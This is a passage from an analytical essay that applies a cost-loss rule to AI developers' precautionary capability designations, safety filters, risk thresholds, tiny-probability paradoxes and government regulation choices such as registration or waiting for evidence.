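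But a much cruder principle, such as "act whenever you cannot rule the danger out", would have led to most of the same decisions. OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5.3-Codex in February and for Astra in August, although pausing development is far more burdensome than asking some users to prove their identity. Taken literally, the phrase sets the same standard for every measure, however burdensome. OpenAI may well have weighed the burdens in private, but its announcements do not show how.

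A model that narrowly missed designation is a better test of the rule, because the rule and the companies' policies can then lead to different decisions. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to treat as "High". On the test OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. GPT-5.2-Codex was clearly weaker at simulated network attacks, but it is hard to believe that the probability of danger was negligible for one model and high enough to act on for the other. If the safeguards were cheap, GPT-5.2-Codex probably should have had them too.

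The companies' capability thresholds also stay fixed when safeguards become cheaper. The CB-1 definition does not include cost, so the lower cost of Anthropic's filter can affect the decision only through the judgement of the people applying the definition.

Finally, a company may have other reasons to act early, such as avoiding lawsuits or getting a release approved sooner. The record is consistent with the cost-loss rule but is weak evidence that anyone followed it.

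### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026, Anthropic explained why it was replacing its old policy with version 3.0. It said the old one had worked well in some respects, pushing the company to build better filters, and that ASL-3 had been possible at "reasonable costs" to its operations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the first version, and some companies had added filters against biological weapons.

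Anthropic expected the higher levels to be much harder. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. For a company acting alone, such a measure is enormously expensive and not very effective, so the action threshold can be above 100%. A policy that required the measure anyway would have forced the company to stop or to redefine the requirement until it could meet it. Anthropic said that redefining the requirement would undermine the policy's purpose.

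Version 3.0 therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The company also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress on them.

Another reason for the change was political. Anthropic had hoped that announcing a model had reached a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But governments moved slowly and had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also blamed its own uncertainty, because a designation made as a precaution gave others only a weak reason to follow.

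### What a designation tells outsiders

The weakness follows from the low threshold. Suppose that a developer assesses 100 models over several years and that its probabilities are accurate. It gives 60 of them a 1% probability of danger, 25 a 5% probability, 10 a 20% probability and 5 an 80% probability. About eight of the 100 are then dangerous. The table shows what happens if the developer designates every model above a given threshold. (The figures are averages, so they include fractions of a model.)

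| Action threshold | Models designated | Dangerous models designated | Share of designated models that are dangerous | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 3.9 |
| 10% | 15 | 6 | 40% | 1.9 |
| 2% | 40 | 7.3 | 18% | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 7.9 | 8% | 0 |

A developer with a cheap filter is right to use a low threshold, because it then misses very few dangerous models. But a low threshold also means that an outsider who knows only that a model was designated can be much less confident that it is dangerous. At a threshold of 2%, a designated model has an 18% probability of being dangerous. At 0.5%, every model is designated, so designation provides no information about danger.

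Suppose that a government is considering an expensive rule for the whole industry, which would be worth its cost at a probability above 30%. A designation would justify the rule if the developer's threshold were 10%, but not if it were 2%. By making the right decision about its own filter, the developer has made its announcement less useful to the government. (Weather warnings issued at a low probability have the same weakness.)

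The argument is weaker when other companies are deciding whether to copy a cheap filter, because their thresholds are also low and an 18% probability of danger exceeds them. An undesignated model is also more likely to be safe when the threshold is low. About 4% of undesignated models are dangerous when the threshold is 50%, compared with 1% when it is 2%.

Developers could avoid most of the problem by publishing their probabilities as well as their decisions. The government in the example could then pick out the five models at 80% and ignore the rest. Anthropic's reports give some of this information. For Mythos 5, Anthropic described the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and very uncertain. That is more informative than a label, but readers could reasonably take "low" to mean anything from one in 20 to one in 10,000.

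A label can also make a company sound more certain than it is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Someone who read only his post would have thought the danger was established, but OpenAI said in the model's system card that it could not be certain the model had the relevant abilities.

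### Arguments over precautionary designation

Teran praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as "High" without definitive evidence, calling this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies. The best argument for it is that tests are slow and limited, so waiting for proof would usually mean releasing the model unprotected in the meantime. Acting early also gives a company time to find faults in its safeguards while a failure is less likely to be disastrous.

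Teran praised the decision to act, but she left open whether the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, whether OpenAI could detect misuse quickly, and how it would vet researchers without obstructing them. A designation that leads to an ineffective filter has drawbacks and little benefit.

Precautions often burden people who did not choose them. A biologist using Fable 5 in June 2026 lost access to the best available model for most of their work because of a threshold that Anthropic believed had not been reached. Some of that work could have led to treatments or defences against disease. Those losses belong in C, but they are harder to count than computing bills, and a company under pressure to release a model may give them too little weight. This objection is strong against broad safeguards but fairly weak against a filter that blocks one question in 2,000.

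Precaution can also reduce the incentive to find out whether the danger is real. Anthropic analyses a threshold less closely once the protections are in place. This saves effort on a decision about a cheap filter, but governments and other companies may need the missing analysis for their own decisions.

SecureBio objects that companies are making these choices largely by themselves, with uneven results. It wants independent testing of dangerous biological skills and a national standard for who may use them. Such a standard would protect the public from a company that set its threshold too high and give scientists somewhere to complain about one that set it too low.

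## Very large losses and unreliable probabilities

Some people fear that AI could do far more harm than a $100 billion loss, and could even cause human extinction. The action threshold, C/(eL), falls towards zero as the loss grows, so a large enough loss seems to justify any affordable measure against any imaginable danger.

In *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel tells AI regulators to "avoid Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can keep raising the promised reward until the expected value of handing over the wallet exceeds the value of the wallet.

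Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, come close to the reasoning that worries Broughel. They write that nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but that the risk is generally agreed to be "non-zero". They argue that international law obliges states to act because the harm would be so large. Under the cost-loss rule, a probability above zero does not by itself justify acting, because the threshold is also above zero. Druzin and colleagues also cite stronger evidence, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war this century.

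The threshold can nevertheless become extremely low. Suppose a dangerous model would certainly kill all eight billion people alive. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti used, the loss is $70 quadrillion. A filter that costs $1 billion and prevents 45% of that loss has a threshold of about one in 30 million. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the loss larger still, with no obvious upper limit.

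### Why the problem is hard to escape

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), describe a series of trades. You start with one more year of life, guaranteed, and somebody offers you a 99.9% chance of ten years instead. Each further trade also multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning it by 0.999, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, you have given up a certain year for a chance of less than one in a billion trillion of a vastly longer life.

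Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of avoiding the problem has an unwelcome consequence. You can accept the final gamble, which they call reckless. You can refuse one of the trades, which they call timid because it means passing up a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or you can deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement. The cost-loss rule is reckless in this sense if L has no upper limit.

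Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the reckless answer is the least bad, partly because people who reject it may have to let their decisions depend on distant events they cannot affect. For example, if there is a limit on how much harm can count, the importance of a new disaster depends on how much has already gone wrong. A discovery about suffering in ancient Egypt could then change whether a safeguard is worth having today.

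Bradley Monton takes the opposite view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because people who chase tiny chances of huge rewards will needlessly end up poor. His cutoff is about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon had suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day.

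Those cutoffs differ by a factor of 200 billion, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. Whether a danger falls below a cutoff also depends on how the danger is described. A 1% chance of an attack can be divided into a million possible attacks, by different people on different days, each with a one in 100 million chance. Ignoring each of them would mean ignoring the whole 1%. A risk that is negligible when one person takes it may also be significant when many people do. If a billion people each ignored a one in a million chance of starting an epidemic, about 1,000 epidemics would follow.

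Monton's cutoff would not change any of the decisions about AI filters discussed so far. If p is 5%, Righetti's figures imply a chance of about one in 2,200 each year of an epidemic that the model made possible, which is nearly a trillion times Monton's cutoff. Buffon's cutoff could change a decision. If p were 1%, the chance would be one in 11,000, which Buffon would ignore, but the cost-loss rule would still justify switching on a $100 million filter.

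The rule also gives little reason to act on imaginary dangers, because a large L matters only if the measure would reduce the expected loss. Somebody with no evidence about a danger usually has no evidence about how to prevent it either. A ban on some line of research might stop a catastrophe, or it might stop the discovery that would have prevented one. If neither is more likely, the expected averted loss is about zero, however large L is. A filter against biological weapons is different, since tests show that it blocks information an attacker would need.

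### When cheap measures add up

Measures that are each worth taking can together be a heavy burden. The newsletter From the New World cites an estimate by the policy analyst Will Rinehart that a single US reporting rule for AI could take a business up to 1,140 hours. Thirty such rules could take up to 34,200 hours, about a year of full-time work for 17 people. A large developer could easily absorb this work, but a start-up with ten employees could not comply.

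A long list of rules can be worth its cost. If each of 30 rules addresses a different danger and averts $2 of expected harm for every $1 it costs, the whole list does too. But if analysts have overestimated every probability by a factor of ten, all 30 cost more than they save. Long lists of measures against very unlikely dangers are especially vulnerable to this error, because nobody can check the probabilities against experience.

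The sum can also give the wrong answer when several measures address the same danger. Suppose p is 1% and the loss is 100, so the expected loss is 1. Each of ten available measures costs 0.3 and would halve the remaining loss.

The developer should adopt only one of the ten measures. Each costs 0.3, and the first saves 0.5, but once it is in place the second saves only 0.25. Comparing each measure separately with doing nothing makes all ten look worthwhile, because it counts much of the same averted loss repeatedly. Together they would cost 3, which is three times the entire expected loss.

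The remedy is to compare each new measure with the risk that remains after the existing ones, as in the step-by-step list of safeguards. A simpler check is that total spending on one danger should never exceed pL. Regulators are more likely than a single company to overlook this limit, because different agencies may each justify a rule by the same catastrophe.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

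Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the numbers themselves. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways of arriving at a probability:

- An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. But there is no set of past cases similar enough to human extinction by AI.
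- Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids. But there is no comparable theory of how AI and society will develop.
- Forecasters can use their judgement. But their estimates of extinction risk differ enormously, and nobody can test their skill at predicting events that are so rare or have never happened.

They argue that a government that relies on such a forecast is treating a guess as a measurement. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible, though they do not conclude that the risk is zero.

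The second half of that test is much stricter than the cost-loss rule. A fire extinguisher is worth buying because a fire might happen, but it would fail the test in a building that could not burn. One reader replied on AI as Normal Technology that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make things worse. Another reply, published by Lawfare, argued that waiting could mean restricting a dangerous technology too late.

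Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about extinction, and their argument applies less well to p. Developers can test for a capability and sometimes find out whether they were right, as OpenAI did with Astra within a month. A developer that recorded its probability for every model could eventually check whether about 20% of the models it rated at 20% turned out to be dangerous.

The objection is much stronger against L, because the weakest part of Righetti's estimate is how many people would attempt an attack. Forecasters also greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial, which was an easier question.

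### Deciding with a range of probabilities

A developer only has to know whether p is above the threshold, so it does not always need a precise probability. Suppose its experts disagree so much that it can only say p is between 3% and 40%. The table applies this range to filters at the three prices from the earlier estimate, assuming that each filter prevents 45% of the loss.

| Yearly cost of the filter | Threshold if the loss is $100 billion | Decision | Threshold if the loss could be $10 billion to $1 trillion | Decision |
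|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.22% | Use it | 0.02% to 2.2% | Use it |
| $1 billion | 2.2% | Use it | 0.22% to 22% | Unsettled |
| $15 billion | 33% | Unsettled | 3.3% to above 100% | Unsettled |

If the loss is $100 billion, the experts can agree to use either of the cheaper filters even if they disagree about p. They cannot settle whether to use the $15 billion filter, because its threshold falls within their range of estimates for p.

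The right-hand columns show how much the reply depends on knowing L. When the loss could be anywhere in Righetti's range, the disagreement leaves only the decision about the cheapest filter unaffected. Even that decision is unsettled if the filter's effectiveness is in doubt. If it prevents about 9% of the loss instead of 45%, and the loss is only $10 billion, its threshold is about 11%.

When the range spans the threshold, the developer needs another way to decide. It could weight the values in the range by how plausible they are and use the average, which is the only probability the cost-loss rule requires. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the weights are also guesses.

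The developer could instead choose the action whose worst mistake would be smaller. With a loss of $100 billion, using the $15 billion filter when p is really 3% would waste about $14 billion, while leaving it off when p is really 40% would forgo a net benefit of about $3 billion. By this rule, the developer should leave the filter off. When there are only two actions, the rule is equivalent to comparing the threshold with the midpoint of the range, here 21.5%.

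This method avoids weights, but it makes the decision depend on the ends of the range. If one alarmed expert persuaded the others to raise the top from 40% to 80%, the midpoint would rise to 41.5% and the decision would reverse. More testing is often a better response.

### A fixed limit on risk

Some people would set a limit on risk and require developers to stay below it, whatever the price of protection. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a good threshold as marking the point where risk stops being tolerable, and they want it to be quantitative. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies similarly promised to identify the risks that would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards.

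Anterola and colleagues worked out what such a limit could mean for cyberattacks. As a reference, they used $1 billion of added harm a year, a figure taken from laws in California and New York. They estimated the harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

Their method divides cybercrime into ten kinds. For password theft through deceptive messages, they start from 80 million attempts a year and assume that public access to the model would add another 20%. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success does $10,000 of damage, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year, which they then adjust for how the developer releases the model.

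| Release condition | Added harm a year | Below $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion | No |
| Public access through the developer | $67.9 billion | No |
| Public access with a safety filter | $39.3 billion | No |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | Yes, if audits confirm it |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion | Yes |

Anterola and colleagues consider only the last condition clearly acceptable. Vetted access meets the limit in their calculation, but they want independent audits to check that it keeps attackers out. To meet the limit, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them.

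The exact figures are unreliable because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, including how much each release condition reduces the harm, and assumed that AI gives defenders no help. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as password theft and simple malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. But excluding all of those crimes would still leave about $18 billion, so their conclusion about unfiltered public access is fairly robust.

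A fixed limit and the cost-loss rule can disagree about whether to allow public access with a filter. Suppose, using an invented figure, that legitimate users would gain $60 billion a year more from a filtered public release than from vetted access. The fixed limit forbids the public release, because $39.3 billion of harm is far above the $1 billion limit. The cost-loss rule allows it, because restricting the model to vetted users would avert another $39 billion of harm but cost $60 billion. If the public release were worth only $30 billion more, both rules would forbid it.

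The cost-loss rule can also require more than the fixed rule. Once the developer has restricted the model to vetted users, the remaining $320 million of harm is below the limit, so the fixed rule requires nothing more. If a further safeguard costing $10 million could halve that harm, the cost-loss rule would require it.

One reason for a fixed limit is fairness. Most people whose passwords are stolen would not gain from the public release, and $60 billion of benefits to others does not compensate them. A fixed limit is also harder for a company to manipulate. Under the cost-loss rule, a company could try to avoid restrictions by exaggerating their cost, and outsiders would struggle to check.

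But a fixed limit treats a release worth $60 billion the same as one worth nothing. The $1 billion figure is also somewhat arbitrary here, because California's law uses it for the damage from a single incident, while most of the estimated harm comes from many small crimes. Anterola and colleagues accept this mismatch and do not offer their calculation as a complete rule for release decisions.

The two approaches can be combined. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats industrial risks above a certain level as unacceptable whatever their benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below that level, companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A similar system for AI would set a firm upper limit on risk and require cheap safeguards even below it.

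### Registering models or waiting for evidence

Governments also have to decide whether to make rules before they understand the danger. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think the answer depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

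One example from Casper and colleagues is a requirement to register any AI system whose development exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing. The government would learn who was building the most powerful systems. Some companies would do unnecessary paperwork, a drawback the paper calls "practically negligible" beside the possible harm. This is the cost-loss argument for a cheap measure, and registration also produces evidence for later decisions.

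The legal scholar John McGinnis has long argued against regulating AI for existential risk. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, called regulation infeasible and wanted governments to support the development of "friendly" AI instead. *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) develops the case against regulating now:

- Regulators could not tell which research was dangerous, so they would hold back useful progress.
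- The threats are neither imminent nor probable, which makes them even harder to identify.
- National rules could give an advantage to hostile countries, and no one could reliably verify an international ban.

In the terms of the rule, these are claims that C is high, p is low and e is low or even negative. They are strong arguments against banning a line of research, especially in only one country, but much weaker ones against registration, which does not require officials to recognise dangerous research and does not stop anyone from doing it. The claim that the threats are not imminent has also become harder to defend for cyberattacks, though a model like Astra is not necessarily an existential threat.

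Others defend waiting on more general grounds. Stout (2025), in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, argues that the best response to uncertainty is often to wait for more information, and Dickinson and Frazier (2025) think lawmakers are far more likely to err through haste than delay. The Dispatch compares waiting to a business keeping its options open, and notes that more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents are already relevant to AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law should not chase technology.

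The option to wait is valuable mainly when a rule is hard to repeal. Suppose that a rule costs 1 a year and averts 12 a year if a danger is real, which has a probability of 10%. Within a year, everybody will know whether it is real. Over ten years, the expected gains are:

- 2 from adopting the rule now with no possibility of repeal
- 9.9 from waiting a year and adopting it only if the danger is real
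- 10.1 from adopting it now and repealing it after a year if the danger is not real

Waiting is far better than an irreversible rule but slightly worse than a reversible one. Laws are often hard to repeal, so the advocates of waiting have a point about broad restrictions, though a weaker one if the restrictions have an expiry date.

The example also assumes that the evidence arrives whatever the government does. Casper and colleagues doubt this, because lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, in case the documents are used against them in court. If companies keep fewer records of danger when nobody requires them, a government that waits for evidence may wait a long time.

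Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burden of their full programme, which has 15 goals, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Some of these would take far more work than registration. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do several of the most demanding ones. A cost or computing threshold would also spare most start-ups, which a long list of rules would hurt most, even if each rule were easy to follow.
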